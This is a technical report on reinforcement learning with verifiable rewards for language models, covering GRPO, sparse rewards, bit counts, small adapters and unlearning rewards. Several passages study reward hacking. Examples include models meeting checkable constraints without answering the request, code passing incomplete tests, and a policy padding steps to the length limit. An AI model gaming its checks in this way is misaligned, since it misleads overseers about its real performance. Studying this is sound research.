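# Must verifiable rewards be sparse? What a checker observes, how it scores, and what language models learn from it

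## How a checkable output becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model using a program that scores what the model writes. The program may compare the last number in a solution with an answer key, or run code against a set of tests. Training then makes the kinds of output that scored well more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, named the method and applied it to school mathematics, competition mathematics and instructions with checkable constraints such as length or format. A correct output scored 10 points, and any other output scored 0.

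Most later work kept that two-valued form, and some authors now treat it as part of what "verifiable" means. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes mathematics and code as domains where a reward function can check the answer and return "a sparse, binary signal", and contrasts them with finance, where an expert's judgment comes in degrees. Whether a verifiable reward has to be sparse depends on what "verifiable" and "sparse" mean, and on how the training algorithm uses the score.

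### From a score to a change in the model

A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software samples one according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different text on different runs. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy when viewed as a probability distribution over outputs. A rollout is one complete output sampled from the policy during training.

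In each training step, the trainer samples rollouts for a batch of prompts, and a reward function gives each rollout a number. An optimizer then adjusts the model's parameters so that tokens in high-scoring rollouts become more probable in their contexts and tokens in low-scoring ones less so. In the textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert writes the adjustment for one token as the product of the direction in parameter space that makes the token more likely and a scalar weight. A positive weight raises the token's probability, and a negative one lowers it. The update contains no reference answer or correction, so the policy learns about quality only through the weights on text it has already produced.

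The raw reward would make a poor weight. With rewards of 0 and 1, for instance, no rollout would ever push a token's probability down directly, and an easy prompt would push harder than a difficult one simply because more of its rollouts succeed. Trainers therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of what the policy normally earns on the prompt. The older algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization) obtains the baseline from a second neural network, often about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) did away with that network and introduced group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which samples a group of G rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with one another. Each rollout gets an advantage:

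advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for each correct attempt and 0 for each wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong attempt gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58.

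That number then becomes the weight on every token of the rollout. If a correct solution contains a false start, the false start also gets +1.73, and if a wrong solution fails only in its last line, the sound lines before it still get −0.58. Training relies on averaging to correct for this, since over many rollouts sound steps should appear more often in correct solutions. The full GRPO objective also divides by the rollout's length, limits how far one training step can move a token's probability, and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model, but none of these shows which tokens were right.

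*DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant with a score at the end of each reasoning step. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and all later steps. The step scores came from a learned model, but the calculation does not require one.

### Groups that produce no update

Because rollouts are compared with one another, a prompt contributes nothing to the update when all G rollouts earn the same reward. In such a group, called uniform, each reward equals the group mean, so every difference from the mean is zero.

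Under a binary reward the chance of this is easy to derive. Let p be the probability that the policy succeeds on a given prompt, and let the trainer draw the G rollouts independently. All of them succeed with probability p multiplied by itself G times, p^G. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The two cases exclude each other, so their probabilities add:

chance of a uniform group = p^G + (1 − p)^G

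For p = 0.1 and G = 8 the first term is 0.00000001 and the second is 0.43. A prompt that the policy solves one time in ten thus yields no update in 43% of its groups, practically always because all eight attempts failed. The formula is symmetric, so a prompt solved nine times in ten loses the same share, there because all eight attempts succeeded. Larger groups help a good deal at moderate difficulty and much less on very hard prompts:

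| Success rate p | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | under 0.01% | practically 0 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.001 or 0.999 | 99% | 98% | 94% |

The effect is less drastic in groups with both correct and incorrect rollouts. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that for binary rewards a prompt's update equals the contrast between its correct and incorrect rollouts multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, √(k(G − k))/G, where k is the number of correct rollouts and G is the group size. With eight rollouts, the multiplier is 0.5 for an even split and 0.33 for a single success, so a single success still gets two thirds of the largest possible multiplier. If no rollout is correct, the update is zero.

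Real problem sets contain many prompts that a model almost always or almost never solves. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems on which the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 had made 64 attempts each. At G = 8, 44% of the problems would give no signal, and at G = 64, 17% would. The model had solved 11.2% of the problems either every time or never. Bay and Yearick count these as giving no signal at any group size, though a problem the model failed 64 times may still have a small chance of being solved.

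The share of groups with uniform rewards also tends to grow during training. In a GRPO run on MATH, a set of competition problems, with groups of eight, *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports groups with no spread in reward at 58.77% of 16,882 training steps, up from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late. As the policy improves, some hard prompts start to produce mixed rewards, but others that used to produce them become prompts it always solves. *DAPO* (2025) also records a rise in fully solved prompts. It samples extra prompts and discards the uniform groups until the batch is full.

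That keeps the batch full but requires extra sampling. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that, for a prompt with success rate p, collecting at least one success and one failure takes an expected 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 rollouts. This is 3 for p = 0.5, about 10 for p = 0.1 and about 100 for p = 0.01.

A small experiment shows how strongly the number of informative groups can depend on p. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained a one-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. With a bare instruction, the untrained model answered 0.08% of questions correctly. At that rate, 99.4% of groups of eight would be all wrong, and a run of 200 steps would produce about 40 informative groups out of 6,400. Three worked examples in the prompt raised the success rate to 18.3%, and by the same formula 80% of groups should then be mixed.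 The training logs showed lower shares in the first step, 72% in one run and 44% in the other. Some of the gap is noise, since a batch had only 32 groups, but the formula should also overestimate the share when it uses an average success rate. Questions differ in difficulty, and a mixture of easy and impossible ones yields more groups that are all right or all wrong than a set of equally hard questions with the same average.

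### What makes a reward verifiable

The discussion so far has assumed rewards of 0 and 1, but GRPO's formula accepts any numbers. The two values come from the verifier, the fixed procedure that checks an output, or from whoever turned the verifier's result into a score.

Definitions of the field differ on how many values a reward can take. *Tulu 3* defines a reward function with two values. *What is RLVR?* (Kyars) refers more broadly to reward signals derived from checkable outcomes, executable feedback and formal validation, without specifying how many values they take. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book, lists a unit test, an exact-match check and an F1 score as programs a model can learn against. An F1 score combines how much of the right material an answer contains with how much of the answer is right, and it can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. *Beyond Binary Rewards*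 (Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues, 2026) splits a reward into the information it extracts and the transformation it applies, and states explicitly that verifiability and sparsity are independent.

This report uses "verifiable" in its broader sense. A reward is verifiable if anyone can recompute it from the output and fixed reference material, such as an answer key, a test suite or a list of words, by a stated procedure and without a learned judge. This definition excludes grades from a language model that applies a rubric, even a frozen model that would return the same grade on a second run, because nobody can follow how it reached the grade.

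A mathematics checker's score depends on its exact procedure, including how it finds the answer in the model's output. *Tulu 3* found that its models often ignored the expected answer format. Trying three ways of extracting the answer instead of one sometimes raised the reported score by up to 10 points, with the same outputs and the same answer key.

Recomputing a score can confirm that the procedure gives that score, but not that the procedure measures the goal. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives the example of code that passes every available test but fails on inputs the tests leave out. A policy that learns to write more such code will earn a rising reward while its real performance declines. This is usually called reward hacking.

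Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) measured a case of reward hacking in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*. Their training prompts combined a request with one to five constraints that a program could check, and the reward was the share of constraints met. Across five model configurations, training raised constraint satisfaction on a separate benchmark from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100, but lowered how well the responses answered the request from 4.51 to 2.96 on a scale of 1 to 10. A strong language model gave these quality ratings, so they deserve some caution, but a drop of that size in every configuration is hard to attribute to the rater. Even a model without this training can meet a constraint without answering the request. When DeepSeek V4 Pro was given a request and told to include exactly five numbers in its response, it returned "No. 0 1 2 3 4"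 and met the constraint in full. Partial credit did not prevent the problem, because the checker tested only the constraints and not whether the response answered the request.

Hou's experiments distinguish this kind of error from random error. When the checker gave the wrong verdict at random 10% of the time, two training runs kept 91% and 106% of the gain from the exact checker. Random flips at that rate shrink the average score gap between right and wrong answers from 1 to 0.8, but right answers still score higher on average. Another checker was far more consistent but tested only whether the response had the required format. With it, the policy learned to produce the format 97% of the time, but two runs kept only 30% and 16% of the accuracy gain.

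### One observation, several scores

The reward function in each of these cases has two parts. The observation is the set of facts about the output that are available to the function, and the mapping is the rule that turns those facts into a number. The two are easy to confuse when the verifier returns a single 0 or 1.

In the blog post *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* (2026), a model must extract four fields from press releases by the NATO-led force in Afghanistan: the date, the province, the type of event and the number of people detained. A program compares each field with a reference record. If the model gets only the province wrong, the observation is "right, wrong, right, right".

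A strict mapping gives 1 only for a perfect form, so this output gets 0. The mapping in the post gives the fraction of fields that match, so the same output gets 0.75. A third mapping could return a separate score for each field, here 1, 0, 1 and 1. All three rewards are equally verifiable, because the program makes the same comparisons each time and anyone with the output and the record can recompute them.

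The policy would learn different things from them, though. In a group of four rollouts with three, three, two and one fields right, the strict mapping gives all four the same score, 0, so there is no update. With the fraction of correct fields as the reward, the scores are 0.75, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and the advantages are about +0.90, +0.90, −0.30 and −1.51. This produces an update, but each rollout still has a single weight, so the wrong province in the first form gets +0.90 along with the three correct fields. With separate scores, the trainer could compare province with province across the group and put the resulting weight only on the tokens that spell out the province.

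Four fields can be right or wrong in 16 combinations. The strict mapping reduces these to two values, and the fraction reduces them to five, since it is 0.75 whichever single field is wrong. Separate scores preserve all 16 combinations. No mapping can restore information that the checking program didn't report. If the program reported only whether the whole form matched, nobody could recover the 0.75 from its report.

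Some choices that seem to concern only scoring also require the checker to observe more. One question in the post is whether inventing a value is worse than leaving a field blank. A designer who thinks so cannot penalize invention more heavily using only a record of matches and mismatches, because both count as mismatches. The program must first record which one occurred. An observation can also be false. In the post's data, 197 of 4,822 records spell the province Paktia as "paktya", so a model that writes the usual spelling is marked wrong on that field. The post's solution is a table of alternative spellings, which changes the check but not the scoring formula.

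### Three meanings of "sparse"

With the pieces separated, it becomes possible to say what people mean when they call a reward sparse. They mean at least three things.

"Sparse" can describe how often rewards arrive. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) treat each token as an action, so a reward for the finished response is zero at every token except the last. They call this signal "entirely sparse". Scores at the end of each reasoning step are denser in this sense, and scores on every token are denser still. "Sparse" can also describe a reward with few possible values. Zaradoukas and colleagues use it this way when they call a binary reward sparse because it doesn't show how close an output came to succeeding. The word can also mean that success is rare, as with the 0.08% success rate of Hou's model.

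These often occur together, which is probably why people use one word for all of them, but each can occur alone. The fraction-of-fields reward arrives once, at the end of the form, but it has five possible values, and a decent policy gets a nonzero reward on almost every attempt. A program that marks each line of a long calculation valid or invalid uses only two values, but it gives many scores per rollout, and most of them may well be 1. Rarity occurs alone in a treasure hunt that can award anything from 1 to 500 points after any move, if an untrained player finds nothing in a thousand games.

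The causes differ as well. The mapping determines how many values the reward can take, within the limits of what the checker observes. Timing depends on whether the program can check parts of an output and whether the designer passes on those results separately. Rarity depends on both the policy and the task. With Hou's questions, grader and model unchanged, adding three examples to the prompt raised the success rate more than two hundredfold. A softer mapping that gives partial credit can still help when success is rare, because a policy may often get two fields of a form right, and earn some reward for them, long before it gets the whole form right.

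Formal definitions of sparseness are uncommon. Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, offer one from general reinforcement learning. They draw a task as a graph whose edges are the possible transitions, meaning an action taken in one state and leading to another, and define

reward density = transitions that pay more than the base reward / all transitions

where the base reward is what an ordinary transition pays, typically zero. A task has sparse rewards if this ratio is above zero but far below one. They set no threshold, so the definition serves mainly to compare tasks.

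They then showed that the ratio is a poor guide to difficulty. In a small map, three of the 101 transitions led to the goal, a density of about 0.03. Blocking up to four unrewarded transitions raised the density slightly by reducing the total, but a player moving at random reached the goal less often. In another task, they added a reward for passing an obstacle and delayed it by zero to four steps. The density was the same in all five versions, but the agents learned better policies when the delay was shorter.

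For a language model, a transition is the addition of one token. A final reward can be nonzero only on the last token, so its density in this sense stays low whatever the mapping. Replacing the strict score with the fraction of correct fields raises the density a little, because more outputs receive a nonzero reward. But density counts all nonzero rewards equally, so a form with one correct field, which scores 0.25, counts the same as a form with four, which scores 1.

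## Final answers in mathematics: one bit per solution

The best-known verifiable reward compares a model's final answer to a mathematics problem with an answer key. The model writes a solution of any length and puts its answer in an agreed place, usually inside a box made with a typesetting command. A program extracts the answer and returns 1 if it is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 if it isn't.

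Testing whether two answers are equivalent is the hard part, because the same number can be written as 1/2, 0.5 or 2/4. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) used 456,285 questions ranging from high-school exercises to Olympiad problems. They converted symbols to a common notation, reduced multiple-choice answers to the chosen option's label, and used SymPy, an algebra library, and Math-Verify, a library for checking mathematical answers, to compare the results. For general-knowledge questions, they required the boxed text to match the reference exactly, so a correct answer in different words would score 0.

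The program checks only the boxed answer. A sound derivation with a slip in its last line gets 0, the same score as an incoherent derivation with a wrong answer. A lucky guess gets 1, and on a question with four options, random guessing is right a quarter of the time. Scoring wrong answers by their distance from the right one would usually not help, because a model can arrive at 41 instead of 42 through a small slip or through a method that has nothing to do with the problem.

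In return, the reward is simple to interpret. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it as 1 for the token that ends a response with a correct answer and 0 for every other token. The average total reward then equals the probability of answering correctly, so a policy that earns more reward is also more accurate by this check.

The exact scores for correct and wrong answers hardly matter. *F-GRPO* (2026) allows a wrong answer to score either 0 or −1, and Tulu 3 gave correct answers 10 points, but all of these choices produce the same advantages after GRPO's normalization. If nothing else is added to the reward, the designer decides only which of the two outcomes scores higher.

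### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek presented in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), made this reward famous. DeepSeek trained a base model of 671 billion parameters with GRPO, without first training it to imitate worked solutions. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 outputs per question, for a total of about 5.3 million outputs over 10,400 steps.

Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The responses also grew much longer, and the model increasingly checked its own work, revisited earlier steps and tried other approaches. These changes could increase the accuracy reward only by making a correct answer more likely. When DeepSeek doubled the length limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, both accuracy and response length jumped.

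DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for the reasoning tasks because its researchers had found that policies exploit such models during large-scale training. Retraining the reward models would also have required more computing power.

Even so, the full reward for R1-Zero was not strictly binary. DeepSeek added an equally weighted format reward for putting the reasoning between designated tags. If the accuracy and format rewards are each 0 or 1, the sum can be 0, 1 or 2, and a total of 1 could come from either part. For the later model DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek also rewarded the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language, because R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese. A program can count those words, so this reward is verifiable, but it can take many values and makes the total depend on the reasoning as well as the answer. The language reward slightly lowered performance,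 but DeepSeek kept it because people found the results easier to read.

### How "verifiable" came to suggest "sparse"

Later papers often describe only the accuracy part of this recipe and treat its form as inherent to verification. *VAPO* (2025), a ByteDance report on training reasoning models, contrasts verifiers, which typically return 0 or 1, with learned reward models, which it calls "dense" because they can score a response anywhere on a scale, such as −4 to 4. Both kinds of score arrive once, at the end of the response, so "dense" can only refer here to the number of possible values.

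Elsewhere, *VAPO* calls the rewards in most language-model training sparse because they arrive only at the last token. The score from −4 to 4 is also sparse by that standard. *VAPO* further links sparsity to long reasoning, which makes nonzero rewards less frequent. It uses the word in all three senses without distinguishing them.

The remedies for sparse rewards show why the senses of "sparse" need separating. *VAPO* trains with a version of PPO, in which a second network estimates the value of an unfinished response. Under a common setting, the influence of the final reward is multiplied by 0.95 for each token further back, so a hundred tokens from the end it has fallen to 0.95^100, or about 0.006. ByteDance made the factor depend on response length, so that the reward could reach the early tokens of a long solution. It also added a training term to make better use of the rare correct solutions.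 With these and several other changes, and a verifier that still returned only 0 or 1, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 60.4 on AIME 2024, more than 10 points above the result *DAPO* had reported for the same base model.

*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) also treats binary correctness as the natural reward where exact verification is possible. It goes further by citing partial success, where a response meets some requirements and misses others, as a reason to use a learned verifier. A learned verifier makes sense for the tasks it studies, where exact reference answers may not exist, but partial success alone doesn't call for one. A program that can check each requirement exactly can also return the share that the response met.

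### How much a binary reward can convey

Information theory gives a precise limit on what a 0 or 1 can convey. The entropy of a reward is the average amount of uncertainty that learning its value removes, measured in bits. For a policy that succeeds with probability p, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5 and falls toward zero as success becomes nearly certain or nearly impossible. The formula averages over two very different events:

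| Success rate p | Average bits per reward | Bits from a success | Bits from a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 3.32 | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 6.64 | 0.014 |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 9.97 | 0.0014 |

If the policy solves a problem one time in a hundred, a success provides 6.64 bits of information. But the trainer samples about 99 failures for each success, and each failure provides almost none, so the average is only 0.08 bits per attempt.

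A final reward with m possible values can convey at most log₂ m bits. In the form-filling task with four fields, the limit is 2.3 bits for the fraction of correct fields and 4 bits for the record of which fields are correct. The reward can convey less than this. For example, if a policy always gets exactly three fields right, the fraction is always 0.75, so its entropy is zero and it conveys no information.

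The relation between observation and mapping follows from a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Suppose someone wants to learn about a quantity X, has an observation Y, and computes Z from Y alone. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A mapping can throw away information in the observation, but it can't add any. Multiplying a binary reward by 100 or converting it to a decimal number with many digits leaves it with at most 1 bit.

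Even an answer checker may be able to distinguish a response with no readable answer from one with a wrong answer. Suppose that 20% of responses contain no readable answer, 60% contain a wrong one and 20% a right one. The checker's three-way result has an entropy of 1.37 bits. A reward that gives 0 to both kinds of failure has an entropy of only 0.72 bits, so it discards nearly half of the information. Zhu and colleagues kept the distinction when they trained a model to write database queries. They gave a query 1 if it returned the same result as the reference query, 0 if it returned a different result, and −1 if the program couldn't parse it.

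Sampling a group of solutions raises the limit by less than one bit for each added solution. Suppose eight rollouts contain only three different answers. At most one answer can be right, and rollouts with the same answer always get the same reward. The checker can then return only four patterns of rewards, one for each answer being right and one for none. The group therefore conveys at most 2 bits about which answer is correct, compared with the 8 bits that eight independent binary rewards could convey.

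### The case that reinforcement learning is inefficient

*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) had already counted bits in this way, comparing a learning agent to a communication channel and examining what information the agent seeks and retains. The argument became prominent for language models with *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by John Schulman and others at Thinking Machines.

The article is about low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a way to fine-tune a model that uses fewer computing resources. The trainer freezes a large weight matrix W and adds an adapter to it, which is the product of two thin matrices, B and A. Their shared inner dimension is the rank. At rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row, so the adapter has far fewer numbers to train than W. A small adapter can hold only a limited amount of information, and Schulman and colleagues asked how much it would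 need to hold for reinforcement learning.

Their answer begins with the form of the update. For one rollout, a basic policy-gradient algorithm computes

update = (direction that makes the rollout more likely) × advantage

The direction has as many components as the model has trainable parameters, but it depends only on the rollout and the current policy. Given the training history, it carries no information about the unknown reward function R. Only the advantage does. With everything conditional on that history,

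I(update; R) ≤ I(direction, advantage; R) = I(advantage; R | direction) ≤ H(advantage)

The first step follows from the data-processing inequality, because the trainer computes the update from the direction and the advantage. The equality holds because the direction alone carries no information about R. The last step holds because no quantity can carry more information than its own entropy. If the advantage can take B distinct values, the limit is log₂ B bits per rollout, regardless of the model's size. Researchers write this limit as O(1) because it doesn't grow with the number of tokens in the rollout.

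Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given text, supplies information with every token. Schulman and colleagues estimated that reinforcement learning supplies about 1,000 times less information per token when responses are a few thousand tokens long. Their experiment on the MATH competition problems used 10,000 problems with 32 samples each, which could provide at most about 320,000 bits at one bit per sample. A rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 has about 3 million parameters, roughly nine times that number. By the same count, DeepSeek-R1-Zero received at most 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte.

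In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord extended the comparison to how much information a model receives per token and per hour of training. In pretraining, where a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, each token can supply up to about 16 bits at first and perhaps 3 bits later. A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives its single reward, which comes to less than 0.0001 bits per token. For long software tasks, Ord guessed that each attempt takes a million output tokens, which would supply less than one bit per million tokens. Across these cases, he estimated that the model receives 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than in pretraining.

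Ord inferred that reinforcement learning may produce deep but narrow skills. Pretraining teaches thousands of subjects that nobody specifically selected, so a gain on one benchmark used to come with gains in many untested areas. Reinforcement learning provides far less information, so training on selected tasks might bring fewer of these side benefits. The bit count alone can't establish this hypothesis. Ord also acknowledged that the calculation gives an upper limit, that models may not use all the information they receive, and that some bits are worth much more than others.

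Both calculations assume a policy-gradient update with one reward per rollout and very few possible reward values. Thinking Machines noted that the limit is not "a fundamental property of RL". An agent that also learned to predict what its environment does next, for example, could get much more information from each episode. A designer can also keep policy gradients and raise the limit from 1 bit to T bits by giving each rollout T separate binary scores.

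The same comparisons can yield very different amounts of information, depending on what the checker reports. Suppose a model must guess a secret string of 20 zeros and ones, and a program always compares the guess with the secret at all 20 positions. If the program returns 1 only for a perfect match, the first guess yields about 0.00002 bits, since it will almost certainly fail and rule out just one of 1,048,576 possibilities. If the program returns the number of correct positions, the first guess yields about 3.2 bits. If it returns a verdict on each position, the first guess yields all 20 bits, which reveals the secret.

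A mathematics answer checker usually makes only one comparison, so changing how its result is mapped to a score can recover very little information. To get many more bits about a solution, the designer would have to check something else, such as the individual steps.

### Why so few bits can be enough

DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned a great deal from at most 5.3 million bits, and other models improve noticeably after a few hundred training steps. One explanation for how so few bits can be enough is that a correct-answer reward carries information only about correctness. Most of the information in a page of text concerns choices that don't affect whether an answer is correct, such as whether the writer put "so" or "therefore", and a model trained to predict the page has to learn those choices too.

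*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes how training with rewards separates useful information from irrelevant detail. If the trainer samples k solutions to a problem, the useful information is in their k rewards, which carry at most k bits. The solutions also differ in many irrelevant ways, but these differences appear about equally often in right and wrong solutions, so their effects tend to cancel over many samples. The effects of features that help to get the answer right accumulate. Supervised fine-tuning has no rewards to compare, so nothing shows which parts of a demonstration mattered.

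The starting point matters as much, because a pretrained model already has language, a large stock of mathematics and some ability to combine them. It may need only a small change to use these more reliably, and a small change can take few bits to specify. That would be far too few bits to teach a randomly initialized network to read. That network would also almost never produce a correct answer, so its rewards would have almost no entropy.

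This account predicts that reinforcement learning should work even when the trainer can change very little of the model.

### Training with very small adapters

Thinking Machines tested this by comparing adapters of different ranks with full fine-tuning, in which every parameter can change. The team rewarded correct answers and tried a range of learning rates in each condition. On MATH and GSM8K's grade-school problems, the rank-1 adapter reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise of the runs. The team chose a Llama model because Qwen models had been pretrained on data that improved their mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds. In a larger experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and harder problems, adapters of different sizes learned at almost the same rate as the fully fine-tuned model, and both developed longer reasoning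 with backtracking and self-checks.

In supervised learning, by contrast, the low-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind at a point that depended on their rank. This difference fits the idea that supervised data can use up a small adapter's capacity, while binary rewards usually can't.

Morris and colleagues trained far fewer parameters. Their method, TinyLoRA, computes the change to each weight matrix from a few trained numbers and a set of fixed random matrices, and lets many layers share the same trained numbers. Training 13 parameters (26 bytes) raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Supervised fine-tuning with the same numbers of parameters reached 83% and 84%.

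Those 26 bytes are 208 bits. Training used 7,500 problems, four samples per problem and three passes through the data, or 90,000 rollouts, so the rewards could have delivered up to 90,000 bits, and the finished adapter can store only a tiny part of that. The improvement evidently needed far fewer bits than the rewards could deliver, so it is hard to argue that this limit held the model back on this task.

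The size of the gain is less certain. In a second table in Morris and colleagues, the untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K, a figure taken from an earlier study, and the model with a 13-parameter adapter trained on harder problems scores 91.8%, a gain of under four points. The average over six mathematics benchmarks is more convincing, rising from 40.3 to 50.1 with 13 parameters and to 53.2 with 196, compared with 55.2 for full fine-tuning.

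The results also depended heavily on the model. With fewer than five trained parameters, Llama barely improved, and in general Qwen needed about a tenth as many parameters to reach the same performance. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. They also suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and that training mainly changed its style, for instance by making its solutions longer. If so, the experiments show how little information it takes to bring out an existing ability, but give little evidence about how much it would take to acquire a new one. They also cover only mathematics.

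However, token-by-token scores can help even when an adapter can store very little. Zhu and colleagues trained a Qwen3.5 model with an ordinary LoRA adapter and binary rewards. They then used it as a teacher to score each token in the output of a copy with a TinyLoRA adapter. After the same number of steps, the copy's reward on mathematics was about 10% higher than that of one trained directly on final answers with the same kind of adapter.

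They also found a use for small adapters beyond saving memory. An update that takes few bits to write down can't store the answers to hundreds of thousands of problems, so if it does well on those problems, it should do nearly as well on new ones from the same source. Zhu and colleagues turned this argument into a mathematical guarantee. Across four domains, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the measured accuracy. The guarantee does not cover problems from a different source.

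### Does a denser reward need a larger adapter?

If an adapter has to store the information in the reward, denser rewards might require higher ranks. Gernitis tested this in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 Stanford course project, by training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on MATH with GRPO and three kinds of reward. These were a binary check of the final answer, a score for each reasoning step from a learned model, and a score for each token from a larger Qwen3 model. For each reward, Gernitis compared five adapter ranks with full fine-tuning, using three random seeds.

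The required rank did not rise. The table shows the share of 100 held-out problems that the models solved. Before training, the model solved 37.5%.

| Reward | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 55.0% | 52.7% | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| Each step, at its peak | 46.7% | 45.7% | 51.0% | 48.3% |
| Each token | 42.7% | 45.0% | 43.0% | 42.0% |

With only 100 test problems, sampling noise is about five percentage points, so small differences between ranks mean nothing.

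Gernitis concluded that the results falsify the capacity hypothesis. That seems too strong, because the runs were short. Each had 100 steps of 16 rollouts, so the final-answer reward, at one bit per rollout, could deliver at most 1,600 bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model has roughly a million parameters and, by the common estimate of 2 bits per parameter, could store about 2 million bits. The per-token reward covered at most 2.5 million tokens, many of them predictable, and it was the only reward that came close to filling the smallest adapter. The study shows that a denser reward doesn't necessarily require a higher rank, but it hardly tested what happens when an adapter is full.

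The final-answer reward supplied the fewest scores and produced the highest accuracy. With the step reward, the policy did well for 20 to 40 training steps, and then its accuracy fell to zero. The training code treated every new line as a step and added up the scores of all later steps, so solutions with many lines produced very large advantages. The spread of advantages peaked at about 9, compared with 1 or less for the other rewards. The policy learned to keep writing steps until it hit the length limit, without ever giving an answer. The step scores came from a model that had no access to the correct answer, so plausible steps could earn reward indefinitely.

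The reward for each token remained stable but taught the policy to resemble the larger model, and accuracy improved only as a by-product. Zhu and colleagues found that a similar reward beat direct training on final answers. Their teacher had already learned from correct-answer rewards on the same kind of problem, which may explain part of the difference. Their adapter was also much smaller, so the two experiments are not directly comparable.

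### Information and usefulness

A low bit count can rule out some kinds of learning. When every solution in a group gets the same reward, for example, the rewards can't show which solutions are better. But a high count doesn't guarantee that a policy will learn anything worthwhile. A reward decided by a fair coin flip for each solution has 1 bit of entropy, the most a pass/fail answer check can have, but it carries no information about the solution.

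Relevant information can also be hard to use. An encrypted answer key contains every answer, but it doesn't help a student who can't decrypt it. Following earlier work on learners with limited computing power, *Verification with Transfer* (2026) distinguishes between information that reaches a learner and information the learner can use.

For the same reason, a mapping that discards information can be better than one that keeps it all. The form with four fields has 16 possible combinations of right and wrong fields. If we assign the numbers 1 to 16 to these combinations at random and use them as rewards, the reward preserves all 4 bits, because anyone with the list of assignments can work out from the number which fields were right. But a perfect form might score 3 while a form with one correct field scores 16, and GRPO would then train the policy to produce the second. The fraction of correct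 fields conveys at most 2.3 bits, but it is a better reward because it rises whenever the policy gets another field right.

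## Forbidden words in machine unlearning: one checker, three rewards

Unlike a mathematics answer checker, a program that searches a text for forbidden words makes many comparisons, one per word. It can report whether it found any, how many, or which ones. Researchers studying machine unlearning have compared several rewards built on this kind of search, using the same model and task.

Machine unlearning means removing specific knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. For example, a person may demand the deletion of personal data under European law, or a publisher may object to a model that reproduces its books. Retraining a large language model for every request would be far too expensive, so most methods adjust the trained model instead.

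### The PURGE reward

*Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2026) turned unlearning into a task with a verifiable reward. Its method, PURGE, starts with a person the model should forget, such as the novelist Stephen King. The model answers questions about King, and GPT-4 reads the answers and lists the names, titles and places that characterize him. After a manual check, PURGE keeps the 50 most descriptive terms as a forget list.

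The policy then answers questions about King in groups, and GRPO compares the answers using this reward:

reward = 1 if the answer contains no term from the forget list, and 0 otherwise

Anyone with the list can recompute the reward without the original training data. GPT-4 helps write the list but doesn't grade the answers.

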